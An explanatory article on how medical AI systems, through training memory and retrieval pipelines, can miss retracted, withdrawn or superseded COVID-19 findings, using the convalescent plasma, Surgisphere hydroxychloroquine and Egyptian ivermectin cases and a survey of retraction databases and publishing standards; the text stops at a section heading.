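# Keeping medical AI current when studies are retracted, disproven or updated: COVID-19 and after

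## How medical findings are withdrawn or replaced, and how AI systems learn of it

Medical AI systems answer health questions, search the medical literature and help clinicians choose treatments. Most recent ones contain a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which is trained on large amounts of text to produce text. These systems draw on medical writing, some of which later turns out to be false, unreliable or out of date. To stay current, they need to receive corrections as well as the original claims. This was unusually hard during the COVID-19 pandemic, because researchers published, disputed and replaced findings within months.

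### Four ways a finding stops being usable

Most medical research is published in journals, which ask other scientists in the field to scrutinise each manuscript and advise whether to publish it (peer review). If an editor later concludes that a published paper is unreliable, the journal retracts it by issuing a formal notice that nobody should rely on it. Many editors follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), an association of journals and publishers. Retraction Watch covers COPE's 2025 guidelines in *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. COPE advises editors to publish the notice as soon as possible once they are convinced. If the concerns are credible but the editor cannot yet decide, COPE recommends an expression of concern, which warns readers that the paper is under question. The warning can lead to a correction, a retraction or no further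 action, and is sometimes permanent. The most notorious COVID-19 retraction concerned hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug.

Preprints, which are papers posted publicly before peer review and often in several versions, have a separate system. medRxiv, a large server for medical preprints, screens submissions for health risks and non-scientific content, and warns readers not to rely on them to guide clinical practice. Authors who no longer stand by a preprint can withdraw it. *Preprint withdrawals* (2023), a policy from medRxiv's sister server for biology, bioRxiv, covers both servers. The withdrawal statement becomes the newest version of the paper, and the DOI, the permanent identifier that other authors cite, leads to it. The server stamps "Withdrawn" on the PDFs of all earlier versions. Since August 2023, more than three years after the first wave of COVID-19 preprints, it has also put "Withdrawn:"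 before the title in the machine-readable record so that search engines and indexes pick it up. The original text stays online under a history tab.

Preprints can be withdrawn quickly. In January 2020 a bioRxiv preprint reported an "uncanny similarity" between parts of the new coronavirus and HIV, and its authors withdrew it within three days under heavy public criticism. It still drew 16,608 tweets, the fourth-highest total among the COVID-19 preprints that Fraser, Brierley and colleagues (2021) studied in *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research*. A preprint on the antiparasitic drug ivermectin, which misled reviewers of the evidence more than any other withdrawn preprint, stayed up much longer before it was withdrawn.

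Many papers appear first as a preprint and then as a journal article, and the two records can differ. Avissar-Whiting (2022), in *Downstream retraction of preprinted research in the life and medical sciences*, searched three large servers for preprints whose journal version had a retraction notice, and found 30. Only 11 of the 30 preprint pages mentioned the retraction, and 5 were marked as withdrawn. The sample is small, but the true rates are probably lower, because Avissar-Whiting could count only preprints that a server had already linked to their journal article.

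Usually, though, nobody withdraws the older study. It was honest and correctly reported, but larger or better studies have since outweighed it. The journal adds no notice because the paper has no fault that an editor could act on.

The last kind of change is to official advice. Doctors seldom act on single studies; they follow recommendations from regulators, national expert panels and the World Health Organization (WHO). When one of these bodies issues a new recommendation, the old one becomes superseded advice, though it was not necessarily wrong when issued. The body replaces the page on its website, but copies in saved PDFs, textbooks and news stories stay the same.

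### Convalescent plasma, outweighed by better trials

Convalescent plasma is blood plasma from people who have recovered from an infection and carry antibodies against it. From April 2020, a US programme sponsored by the Mayo Clinic gave it to more than 100,000 patients in hospital with COVID-19. The programme had no control group, so researchers compared patients who had received plasma with high, medium and low antibody levels, as *Passive Immunity Trial for Our Nation (PassITON)*, the plan for a later trial, explains. Among 3,082 patients, those not on a ventilator died less often within 30 days if the plasma they received was rich in antibodies. This was an observational study, in which researchers record what happens to patients without assigning the treatment. The groups may have differed in other ways, and comparing plasma with high and low antibody levels cannot show that either is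 better than no plasma.

A preprint on the programme's first three months appeared on 12 August 2020. Fraser and colleagues counted it among the ten COVID-19 preprints with the most news coverage. Eleven days after the preprint appeared, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised plasma for patients in hospital with COVID-19. The FDA later said it had relied on experience from earlier outbreaks, laboratory and animal evidence, small trials and the Mayo Clinic data.

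A randomised trial deals with the weakness of observational studies by assigning treatment by chance, so that the groups differ only by luck in everything else. RECOVERY, a trial at 177 British hospital organisations, assigned 11,558 patients either to plasma with high antibody levels or to usual care alone. Abani, Abbas and colleagues (2021) reported in *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* that 1,399 of 5,795 patients in the plasma group and 1,408 of 5,763 in the usual-care group died within 28 days, which is 24% of each group. The rate ratio, meaning the death rate with plasma divided by the death rate without it, was 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.93 to 1.07. The data therefore fit anything from a 7% lower death rate with plasma to a 7% higher one.

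A meta-analysis pools several studies into one estimate, giving more weight to those that provide more information. Abani and colleagues pooled RECOVERY with ten earlier randomised trials and found a ratio of 0.98. RECOVERY provided about eight times as much information as the other trials combined, so the pooled ratio could hardly differ much from RECOVERY's own.

The result of a meta-analysis depends heavily on which studies it includes. *Mortality Benefit of Convalescent Plasma in COVID-19* covered studies up to January 2021 and pooled 23 trials and observational studies. It found that the odds of dying were about a third lower with plasma (odds ratio 0.65). *The Effectiveness of Convalescent Plasma for the Treatment of Novel Corona Virus*, based on a July 2021 search, pooled 16 studies, all randomised trials, and found no significant difference (odds ratio 0.96). Journals do not normally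 retract a meta-analysis when better trials appear, so both papers remain in the databases under similar titles. A program that matches words has little basis for ranking the later one higher.

In February 2021 the FDA narrowed its authorisation to plasma with high antibody levels, for patients early in their illness or with impaired immunity. On 28 December 2021 it restricted the treatment to people with immune systems suppressed by disease or medication. Villa (2021) concluded in *Clinical Memorandum*, the FDA review behind that decision, that most large randomised trials showed no benefit for hospital patients with normal immunity. Villa also lists five earlier revisions of the authorisation, four of which changed only the laboratory tests that manufacturers could use. A newer date on an official document is therefore weak evidence by itself that the advice to doctors has changed.

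Evidence for the remaining patients is thinner. Guideline writers commonly use a four-level scale called GRADE (high, moderate, low or very low) to rate the certainty of evidence, which is how confident they are that the true effect lies close to the estimate. *COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma for the Treatment of Immunocompromised Patients* pooled eight controlled studies, only three of them randomised, and found a 37% lower risk of death with plasma. It rated the certainty as low because of a serious risk of bias. An AI system that called plasma useless against COVID-19 would therefore also misstate the evidence, though it would be closer to the truth for most patients than one still repeating the authorisation of August 2020.

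### Model memory

A language model can state a medical fact in two ways. The simpler way is from model memory, which is what the model can state from training alone. In training, software adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. This process does not index claims by source or date. The training data end at a date called the training cutoff, and a later retraction cannot be in the model's memory until the developer trains it further.

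A retraction issued before a model's training cutoff may not help much, because the training text can include the paper itself, articles that cite it and news stories about it, but only one short retraction notice. Journals are also slow to retract papers. Avissar-Whiting found that those published after 2014 stood for nearly two years on average before retraction, long enough for a developer to train several models on them. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) name outdated knowledge as one of two basic obstacles to using language models in the clinic, and cite an evaluation in which models struggled with questions about newly approved drugs.

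### Retrieval, step by step

The other route is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a document collection and then writes its answer from the results. Kim and colleagues evaluated each step of a typical medical RAG system, using two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 judgements on how the system handled 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The study did not test for retracted papers, but it shows how much can go wrong at each step before anyone checks whether a paper is still valid.

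Medical AI systems draw on collections of abstracts, full papers, guidelines and textbooks. *Text mining approaches for dealing with the rapidly expanding literature on COVID-19*, a 2020 review, notes that many papers are available only as PDFs, which software must convert into plain text. A "Withdrawn" watermark may be lost in the conversion. The larger problem is that a collection goes out of date unless its operator keeps updating it. *Phase 1 of the National Institutes of Health Preprint Pilot* reports that the US National Library of Medicine, which runs the PubMed database, checks daily for retracted articles and weekly for withdrawn preprints, and changes the title of a withdrawn preprint to show its status. An operator who downloaded the records only once would miss any later changes.

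Retractions are probably easiest to catch when papers are collected, because the operator can compare the papers' DOIs with retraction metadata, the machine-readable records of which papers journals have retracted, corrected or questioned. Withdrawn preprints are harder to catch. *Europe PMC in 2023* reports that the staff of Europe PMC, a European literature database, have no central source for withdrawals and track them semi-automatically. There is no list to check for findings that better trials have outweighed.

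Next, the software indexes the collection. It splits each document into passages and typically turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts on similar subjects close together. A document's status is easily lost at this step. If "Withdrawn:" appears only in the title, the software indexes a paragraph from the results with no sign of the withdrawal, unless the developer copies the status and date to every passage.

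When a question arrives, the software searches for the passages closest to it in subject matter, so a paragraph from a retracted trial scores as well as it did before the retraction. Developers can filter by status at this point if the index records each paper's status. Search can also miss a correction that is in the collection. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, experts judged only 21.8% of the top 16 passages relevant, and for 31% of the questions they judged none of the 16 relevant.

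Many systems then apply a re-ranker, which reorders the search results before the model reads them. A re-ranker could lift a new guideline above an old one, or a randomised trial above an observational study, but only if its developer gives it dates and study types to work with. Kim and colleagues added a filter to discard irrelevant passages, trained on the experts' judgements of whether a passage contained the facts that a good answer needed. They also had the system reword its searches. With these changes, average accuracy on medical exam questions was higher than with ordinary RAG for all nine models they tried. An outdated passage that contradicted the expert answer would have counted as irrelevant, so the filter may remove some outdated material, but it was not trained to recognise retractions.

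Finally, the model writes the answer, usually with references. It can take the word "retracted" into account if the word is still in the text it receives, and it can detect that two passages disagree. But it also draws on what it learned in training. Of GPT-4o's references, 11.1% matched no passage that the search had supplied, compared with 34.5% of the Llama model's. The researchers checked a subset of these unmatched references and could not confirm that 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of the Llama model's existed. With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's responses that the experts judged factual fell from 68.0% to 62.0%.

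Stronger models rely less on retrieval, and the two best of the nine did not improve even with the better version of it. This is weak evidence about how models handle changed findings, because exam questions mostly concern settled medicine, which models can answer from memory. If a finding changed after a model's training cutoff and the developer has not retrained the model, it can learn of the change only through retrieval or from the user.

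### Why a pandemic makes this harder

New studies normally take years to reach systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question by a fixed method. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 2.5 to 6.5 years. Within two years of publication, 23% of such reviews lack evidence that could change their conclusions.

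COVID-19 sped up this process. Fraser and colleagues counted more than 125,000 papers on the disease in the first ten months of 2020, of which 30,260 were preprints. Journals in the life sciences normally take about six months to accept a paper, and officials could not wait that long. Of 81 COVID-19 policy documents from the WHO, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control and the British parliament's science office, 52 cited preprints, although preprints typically made up less than a fifth of the references. At the start of the pandemic, there was almost no COVID-19 research to cite. *Clinical Evidence Informing Treatment Guidelines on Repurposed Drugs for Hospitalized Patients* describes how the first guideline writers had to rely on studies of similar diseases such as MERS, another coronavirus infection.

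COVID-19 treatment guidelines changed often. *Pharmacotherapics Advice in Guidelines for COVID-19* records that China had published seven editions of its guideline by 4 March 2020. Australia kept a living guideline, in which a panel revises individual recommendations whenever important new evidence appears. According to *Care for adults with COVID‐19*, the panel updated it 106 times in two years, and it grew from 9 recommendations to 176.

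The Australian panel issued about one update a week. A language model with a training cutoff in the autumn of 2020 would have learned of the FDA's first plasma authorisation but not the RECOVERY result. A retrieval system would have been more likely to be current, but if its operator refreshed the collection once a month, the panel would have issued about four updates between refreshes.

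## The Surgisphere hydroxychloroquine study and what happens after a retraction

### Two weeks in 2020

Hydroxychloroquine is an old treatment for malaria and for autoimmune diseases such as lupus. Doctors began giving it to COVID-19 patients early in 2020 because it had acted against the virus in the laboratory and a few small studies had reported good results. On 22 May 2020 the Lancet, a leading medical journal, published a study that seemed to settle whether the drug worked. *Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (Mehra, Desai and colleagues, 2020) covered 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents. Of these, 14,888 had received hydroxychloroquine or its close relative chloroquine, some of them with a macrolide (a class of antibiotic). The other 81,144 had received neither drug.

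In the untreated group, 9.3% of patients died in hospital, compared with 18.0% of those on hydroxychloroquine alone and 23.8% of those who also took a macrolide. Doctors may give a drug to sicker patients, so the researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and initial severity. After adjustment, the hazard ratio for hydroxychloroquine alone was 1.34 (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 1.46), meaning that treated patients died at about 1.3 times the rate of comparable untreated patients. Dangerous heart rhythm disturbances occurred in 6.1% of patients on the drug and 0.3% of untreated patients. All the data came from Surgisphere, a Chicago company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the paper's four authors.

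The WHO was then giving hydroxychloroquine to one group of patients, or arm, in Solidarity, an international randomised trial. It decided to pause that arm on Saturday 23 May, the day after the paper appeared, and announced the decision on the Monday, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Pauses Hydroxychloroquine Arm Of COVID-19 Clinical Trial*. Over the following week outside scientists raised more and more doubts about the data. At the start of June the Lancet issued an expression of concern, quoted in CIDRAP's *Controversy over data in hydroxychloroquine COVID-19 study grows*, telling readers that the authors outside Surgisphere had commissioned an independent audit.

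The WHO restarted the hydroxychloroquine arm on 3 June, a day before the retraction. The World Economic Forum's *WHO ‘especially worried’ over Central and South America; hydroxycholoroquine trial resumes* (2020) reports that it did so because the trial's safety committee had reviewed the available figures on deaths and found no grounds to stop.

In the Lancet's notice, *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*, Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) explained that Surgisphere had refused to give the auditors the full dataset and its client contracts, citing confidentiality. The three wrote that they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources", and Desai did not sign the notice. The Lancet announced the retraction on 4 June, and the notice is dated 5 June.

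The New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) retracted a second paper that used Surgisphere's data a little over an hour after the Lancet's retraction, according to MORU, a tropical medicine research unit. *Cardiovascular Disease, Drug Therapy, and Mortality in Covid-19* (2020), published on 1 May, covered 8,910 patients in 169 hospitals. It had reassured doctors about two common types of blood-pressure drug. In its data, 2.1% of patients taking one type, ACE inhibitors, died, compared with 6.1% of those not taking them. All five authors, including Desai, signed the retraction letter. Mehra, Desai and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Retraction* that not all of them had had access to the raw data and that they could not validate it.

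Neither notice contains a finding of fraud or a corrected result. They withdraw the evidence and leave open the medical question, which randomised trials answered soon afterwards. WHO's *Solidarity clinical trial for COVID-19 treatments* (2020) records that WHO permanently ended the hydroxychloroquine arm on 17 June, two days after the US regulator revoked its emergency authorisation of the drug. WHO relied on Solidarity's own data, the British RECOVERY trial and a review of other evidence, and concluded that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths in hospital patients. The retracted paper was therefore right that the drug did not help, but its estimate of harm no longer had any support. A chatbot that knew only of the retraction could truthfully tell a user that the best-known study against hydroxychloroquine had been retracted, and leave the user believing that the drug works.

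### A French paper that stood for almost five years

Much of the early enthusiasm for hydroxychloroquine came from a paper by Gautret and colleagues in Marseille, published in the International Journal of Antimicrobial Agents in March 2020. They compared 20 treated patients with 16 controls in a nonrandomized study and reported that the virus had cleared from far more of the treated patients by the sixth day. The analysis left out six other treated patients, of whom three had gone to intensive care and one had died. Critics pointed this out within weeks.

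The journal retracted the paper on 17 December 2024, four years and nine months after publication. In its notice, the journal said it could not confirm that the researchers had obtained ethical approval before recruiting the first patients, or that they had properly handled consent to the antibiotic azithromycin. It also cited concerns that three authors had raised about the methods and conclusions.

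For anyone building an AI system, the delay matters more than the reasons. A language model with a training cutoff before December 2024 was trained on the Marseille paper while it was still in good standing, though also on a great deal of published criticism of it. Checking retraction records would not have helped, because the paper had not yet been retracted.

### Where a retraction is recorded

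The retraction notice is published separately from the paper, with its own DOI, so a program may have one without the other.

PubMed has separate records for the NEJM paper and the retraction notice by Mehra and colleagues. In plain text, the paper's record still has its original title and full abstract, including the death rates. The only sign of the retraction is the label "Retracted Publication" in the list of publication types at the end. The notice's record is labeled "Retraction Notice" and has no abstract.

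PubMed is nonetheless the most reliable of the large literature databases at labelling retracted articles. *Challenges in Identifying the Retracted Status of an Article* examined 150 retracted articles and found that PubMed labelled all of them and linked 147 to their retraction notices. The large commercial databases Scopus and Web of Science labelled 73 of 146 and 82 of 138, respectively. CINAHL, which nurses use, held 23 of the articles and labelled none.

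Crossref, the organisation with which most scholarly publishers register their DOIs, keeps a leaner record intended for software. When a publisher registers a retraction notice properly, the notice's entry has an "update-to" field containing the affected paper's DOI, the type of update and its date. The record therefore relies on publishers to register their notices properly. In September 2023 Crossref held about 14,000 retractions and the Retraction Watch database about 43,000, according to EASE's *Crossref acquires and opens Retraction Watch data* (2023). Together they held about 50,000, so only about 7,000 were in both.

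Crossref bought the Retraction Watch database that month and made it free to use. It has since merged the database's entries into its own query service, where a "source" field shows whether a retraction came from the publisher or from Retraction Watch. The same retraction can appear twice, once from each source.

Retraction Watch's staff gather cases from PubMed, publishers' websites and elsewhere, and check each by hand. They also record why each paper was retracted. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026), which used a copy of the database downloaded in February 2026, counts 111 reason codes. The database separates retractions from expressions of concern, corrections and reinstatements. Crossref's query results don't include the reasons, so a developer has to look up the record number in a separate file, which Crossref updates on working days.

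An operator can therefore pick up a new entry within a day or so after it appears. It is harder to establish how long an entry takes to appear, because that depends on when a publisher registers the notice or a member of staff finds it. For many papers, even the time between publication and retraction is unknown. Frampton, Woods and Scott (2021), in *Inconsistent and incomplete retraction of published research*, could not determine it for 20 of the 46 COVID-19 articles they studied, all of which had been retracted or withdrawn by December 2020.

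### How far the databases disagree

Schneider, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science in *Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources*. They listed the 49,924 DOIs that at least one of the four marked as retracted in April 2023. A follow-up, *Reassessment of the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources* (2024), found discrepancies in more than one in five. Scopus lacked the retraction mark for 32% of the listed items it covered, Crossref for 7% and Web of Science for 4%.

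Some items were wrongly marked as retracted. When Schneider and colleagues checked 201 items by hand, 115 were retracted papers and 59 were retraction notices. A search tool that deletes everything marked "retracted" would also delete those notices, which explain what went wrong.

A later comparison suggests that the problem persists. Tesseract Academy's *scholarly record ontology*, an undated page from a company that has published its data, counts 137,243 DOIs that at least one of four registers lists as retracted. All four agree on 26,407 of them, or 19%. Crossref's own records and the Retraction Watch database, which now belong to the same organisation, agree on 72%. The 19% probably overstates the problem, since a register that covers only some fields will lack many papers without being in error. The page also reports that OpenAlex, a free index of research that many software developers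 use, marks 94.5% of retraction notices as retracted research, while Crossref does so for 0.91%.

### What the NISO practice asks for, and where things stand in 2026

The National Information Standards Organization (NISO), a US standards body, addressed this problem in a recommended practice, *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024). NISO asks publishers to put "RETRACTED:" in front of the title, both in the document and in its metadata. The colon is deliberate, because a dental paper might have a title beginning "Retracted Teeth". Publishers should also watermark the PDF, add the date of retraction to the first page, link the paper and the retraction notice to each other, and send a machine-readable alert to every database that received the original. If publishers and databases had followed these recommendations in 2020, the NEJM abstract would have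 carried its warning at the top.

The NISO document lists 23 pieces of metadata for a retracted paper and 20 for the retraction notice. It classes the reason for retraction as recommended rather than essential. One explanation is that a publisher may legally need a university's consent before making a finding of misconduct public. NISO also warns that people and programs may take a missing tag to mean that a paper has not been retracted.

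All of this is voluntary. In 2025 NISO set up a standing committee to maintain the practice, and NISO's *CREC (Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern) Standing Committee* still lists the 2024 edition. That edition encourages publishers to apply the rules to old retractions "when possible", which leaves the COVID-19 backlog to their discretion.

Developers in 2026 have a free, combined list of retractions that was not available in June 2020. It is refreshed on working days, and software can query it by DOI. People who need a complete list still do not rely on it alone. For *Retractions of publications in radiomics*, a study of papers on the computer analysis of medical images, the corresponding author searched six databases in October 2025, including Crossref and Retraction Watch.

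### Citations after retraction

Researchers continue to cite retracted papers, usually without mentioning the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after the year of its retraction. Only 722, or 5.4%, acknowledged the retraction. The passages date from 2019 or earlier, so the figure describes practice before the pandemic.

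Retracted COVID-19 papers were cited somewhat more critically, mainly because of Surgisphere. By January 2022 Retraction Watch listed 212 entries for retracted COVID-19 papers, including 53 clinical studies that met the criteria for closer analysis. Of 1,036 citations of those 53, 893 (86%) neither mentioned the retraction nor questioned the research. The sample included only the 100 most prominent citations of each heavily cited paper, so the true share could differ a little. The Lancet paper was the most cited, with 1,360 citations in total, and it accounted for 62 of the 143 critical citations in the sample. Without it, 91% of the sampled citations were uncritical.

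Where dates were available, 80% of the citing papers had come out after the retraction, with a median gap of 133 days. Some of these citations were surely careless, but 52% of the citing papers with a known submission date had reached the journal before the retraction. Their authors could not have known about it when they wrote, and a final check of the reference list before publication would have caught the problem.

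The Lancet paper received exceptional attention. Haunschild and Bornmann (2021), in *Can tweets be used to detect problems early with scientific papers?*, collected 42,746 tweets that mentioned it and 67,038 that mentioned its retraction notice. For another retracted paper, on how the coronavirus infects the immune system's T cells, they found 5,428 tweets about the paper and 53 about the notice. Language models learn from this sort of text, so they have had many chances to learn that the Surgisphere study was retracted, but hardly any to learn the same about the T-cell paper. The Lancet paper is therefore probably an easy test of whether a chatbot recognizes retracted studies.

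### Copies that nobody updates

A journal can mark a retraction on its own website but has little control over copies elsewhere. Frampton and colleagues searched for unmarked copies of the 46 articles in their study and found them for 27 (59%), 15 in full and 12 as abstracts only. Most were on preprint servers or on ResearchGate, a networking site where scientists share papers. Two abstracts were in the WHO's collection of COVID-19 literature, and PubMed Central, the US government's archive of full papers, had a complete article that the journal had already removed from its site. A paper claiming a link between 5G phone technology and the virus was on about 60 websites, and six months later it was still on 60, though not all the same ones.

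The ordinary download button delivered an unmarked PDF for 8 of the 12 articles from bioRxiv and medRxiv, but both servers' policy is now to stamp old versions. Journals don't always mark retracted papers either. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* cites a study in emergency medicine that found watermarks on only 39% of retracted papers.

Traces of the Surgisphere papers remained online in several forms after the retractions. A Harvard website holds a PDF of the Lancet article by Mehra and colleagues, printed from the journal's page on 22 May 2020, the day it was published, with the original death rates. *Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*, a summary on the European Academy of Neurology's website, begins by describing the paper as "just published in Lancet". The academy reported the retraction on a separate page,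 but gave its date as 13 June, nine days after the actual date. A year after the NEJM retracted its Surgisphere paper, Frampton and colleagues found that an editorial in the same journal still cited it, with no correction.

### A search tool with its own copy of the literature

A medical search tool whose operator downloaded PubMed's records on 1 June 2020 would hold the Lancet abstract with no retraction label, because the paper had not yet been retracted. Unless the operator updated the records, the tool would go on supplying the study's 18.0% death rate to a language model for years.

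Checking the DOIs in the collection against Crossref's combined list every working day would deal with most of this and takes little effort. The operator then has to copy each result to every passage taken from that paper. The tool also has to distinguish papers from notices and keep the notices.

DOI matching will miss copies that lost their DOI in conversion and versions with a different DOI, such as preprints. Comparing titles and authors would catch many of these, including the Harvard print-out. It would not reliably catch the neurology academy's summary or the NEJM editorial, because each is a new document about the paper, and no register will ever list either as retracted. The operator could find such documents by looking for those that cite each retracted paper, then have a person check the important ones. Some would need no change, since an article may cite a retracted study in passing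 or to criticise it.

When a system finds a match, it can delete the paper or keep it with a label. If it deleted the Surgisphere paper, a user who asked about "the Lancet study" would get an answer from the model's memory, or from whatever summaries were left in the collection. Keeping the paper with a label, next to its retraction notice and the later trials, would let the model explain that nobody could verify the data and that randomised trials found no benefit.

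A label also allows for retractions that don't discredit the findings. Of the 46 articles that Frampton and colleagues examined, six were duplicate publications, including four that journals had printed twice by accident. Authors or journals had withdrawn another nine, saying they planned to update them. A tool needs the reason for a retraction to distinguish these cases from Surgisphere's, but 15 of the 46 had no published reason.

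## The ivermectin preprint and the reviews that relied on it

### Two preprints about one drug

Ivermectin is a cheap drug against parasites, on the market since 1981. Early in 2020 researchers found that it stopped the new coronavirus from multiplying in laboratory cells, but only at concentrations higher than normal doses produce in the blood. The first influential data on patients came from Surgisphere, the company behind the retracted hydroxychloroquine study. In April 2020 a group that included the company's founder posted a preprint on SSRN, a server best known for social science, reporting far fewer deaths among COVID-19 patients who had taken ivermectin.

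Peru added ivermectin to its national treatment guidance in May 2020, and a document written in support of the change cited the preprint. It is unclear how much the preprint influenced the decision, because the laboratory results had already drawn attention to the drug. The preprint disappeared from SSRN around the time scientists began to question Surgisphere's data. Unlike the company's two journal papers, it has no retraction notice explaining what went wrong.

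In November 2020 Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University in Egypt and five colleagues posted another preprint, on Research Square, describing a randomised trial of 600 people. Four groups of 100 were COVID-19 patients, half mildly or moderately ill and half severely ill, who received either ivermectin or hydroxychloroquine on top of standard care. The researchers tested whether ivermectin prevented infection in the other 200, who were health workers and relatives of patients. According to EBGH's *Flawed ivermectin preprint highlights challenges of COVID drug studies* (2021), reprinted from the journal Nature, the results seemed to show that the drug cut deaths by more than 90%. Eduardo López-Medina, a Colombian paediatrician who ran his own ivermectin trial, told Nature that the preprint was one of the first papers to persuade people that ivermectin worked in a clinical trial.

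### How outsiders found the problem

Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, was among the first to notice problems with the preprint. In *Why was a major study on Ivermectin for COVID-19 just retracted?* (2021), he reported that the researchers had apparently plagiarised large parts of the text and might have fabricated their data. They had also registered the trial only after posting their first results, although registration is meant to fix a trial's plan in advance.

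The preprint linked to its data on a file-sharing site that charged $9 a month. Lawrence paid, found that the file had a password, and correctly guessed that it was 1234. He then asked for help from Nick Brown, who specialises in finding errors in published numbers.

In *Some problems in the dataset of a large study of Ivermectin* (2021), Brown reported that a run of 18 patients appears three times among the severely ill controls, with the same dates, the same length of stay and the same misspelling of "cough". Almost all the initials are identical or differ by one letter. Brown counted about 79 records that looked like copies, all among the 200 control patients. The file listed one patient as leaving hospital on 31 June, a date that does not exist. The preprint gave a mean age of 56.7 for the first group, but Brown calculated 47.5 from the spreadsheet.

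EBGH reports that Research Square withdrew the preprint on 14 July 2021, citing "ethical concerns". Elgazzar told Nature that the server had given him no chance to defend the work. The preprint had been online for eight months and had 30 citations, by Brown's count from Google Scholar.

### The estimate that relied on it

Some of those citations came from meta-analyses that had included Elgazzar's patients in their totals. Andrew Hill, a pharmacologist at the University of Liverpool, led the best documented one. *Meta-analysis of randomized trials of ivermectin to treat SARS-CoV-2 infection*, a preprint that Hill, Abdulamir and colleagues posted on the same server in January 2021, pooled 18 trials with 2,282 patients. Journals had published only five of the 18. Elgazzar and a colleague from the Egyptian trial were among the review's co-authors.

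In the six trials that recorded at least two deaths, 14 of 658 patients on ivermectin died (2.1%), compared with 57 of 597 controls (9.5%). Dividing 2.1 by 9.5 gives a risk ratio of 0.22, which compares the two groups' risks of dying, much as the rate ratio did in the plasma trial. Hill and colleagues instead calculated a risk ratio for each trial and took a weighted average, which came to 0.25.

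The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.12 to 0.52, so the data were consistent with anything from a 48% to an 88% lower risk of death. Researchers call this result statistically significant because the whole interval lies below 1. But the interval accounts only for chance and genuine differences between trials, not for the possibility that some patients were invented.

Hill and colleagues rated 11 of the 18 trials as poor in quality, noted that the estimate rested on only 71 deaths, and wrote that the evidence did not yet justify approving the drug. Paul Sax, an editor at the journal Open Forum Infectious Diseases who accepted the review for publication, writes in NEJM Journal Watch's *The Rise and Fall of Ivermectin* (2022) that Hill had also contacted the researchers behind the largest trials, who repeatedly assured him that their data were sound.

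The journal version of Hill's review appeared on 6 July 2021, eight days before Research Square withdrew the Egyptian trial. The journal issued an expression of concern on 9 August. The next day, Retraction Watch's *Ivermectin meta-analysis to be retracted, revised, say authors* (2021) noted that the review still had no link to the warning. The journal later retracted the review, and Hill's team revised it without the Egyptian trial.

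### The estimate without the suspect trials

The revision, *Meta-analysis of Randomized Trials of Ivermectin to Treat SARS-CoV-2 Infection* (Hill, Garratt and colleagues, 2021), also excluded a Lebanese trial because an analysis of its raw data suggested that it too contained duplicate patients. The estimate had already been shrinking as results from new trials came in, and it shrank further with each exclusion.

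| Version | Risk ratio for death (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Hill's first presentation, around January 2021 | 0.17 (0.08 to 0.35) |
| Preprint, January 2021 | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.52) |
| Journal version, July 2021 | about 0.44 (reported as a 56% reduction) |
| Revision without the two suspect trials | 0.62 (0.39 to 0.99) |
| Revision, also without trials at high risk of bias | 0.90 (0.57 to 1.42) |
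| Reanalysis of 2022, trials at low risk of bias only | 0.96 (0.56 to 1.66) |

An apparent benefit remained after the suspect trials were removed. The ratio was 0.62, just inside the usual limit for statistical significance, and that result depended on a single Iranian trial whose treatment and control groups had differed from the start. Nobody had withdrawn that trial, but Hill and colleagues excluded it and others they judged to be at high risk of bias, and the ratio rose to 0.90.

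The figure of 0.90 also shows why a program should not calculate such estimates by adding up deaths across trials. In the eight remaining trials, 25 of 894 patients on ivermectin died, compared with 46 of 954 controls. Dividing the two rates gives 0.58, a misleadingly large benefit, because 25 of the 46 control deaths came from one Brazilian trial of severely ill patients, which had 115 controls and only 53 patients on ivermectin. In that trial, 22% of controls and 23% of ivermectin patients died. Averaging the trials' own ratios avoids making the control group look worse just because it had more of these severely ill patients.

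In early 2022 the team published a fuller analysis, *Ivermectin for COVID-19*, which grouped the trials by quality. The risk ratio for death was 0.08 (0.02 to 0.35) in the potentially fraudulent study and 0.96 in the trials at low risk of bias. The confidence interval for the low-bias trials included a 44% lower risk of death, so they had not yet ruled out a useful effect.

### What the larger trials found

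Larger trials mostly tested ivermectin in people who were not in hospital. TOGETHER, a placebo-controlled trial in Brazil, reported in 2022 on 1,358 patients at risk of severe illness. Among them, 14.7% of those on ivermectin and 16.3% of those on placebo were hospitalized or needed long observation in an emergency unit, a relative risk of 0.90 (95% credible interval 0.70 to 1.16). In ACTIV-6, an American trial with about 1,600 outpatients, the median time to recovery was 12 days with ivermectin and 13 with placebo, a difference that chance could explain.

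Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews, reached a similar conclusion in an update described in the Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine's *Ivermectin for COVID-19 review update*. The reviewers included 11 trials, five in hospital patients with moderate illness and six in outpatients with mild illness. They found no evidence to support using ivermectin to treat or prevent COVID-19, and rated about half of the study results as at low risk of bias.

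As with hydroxychloroquine, a chatbot should rely on these later trials and reviews, because withdrawing one study could not show that the drug was ineffective.

### Why software misses a withdrawn preprint

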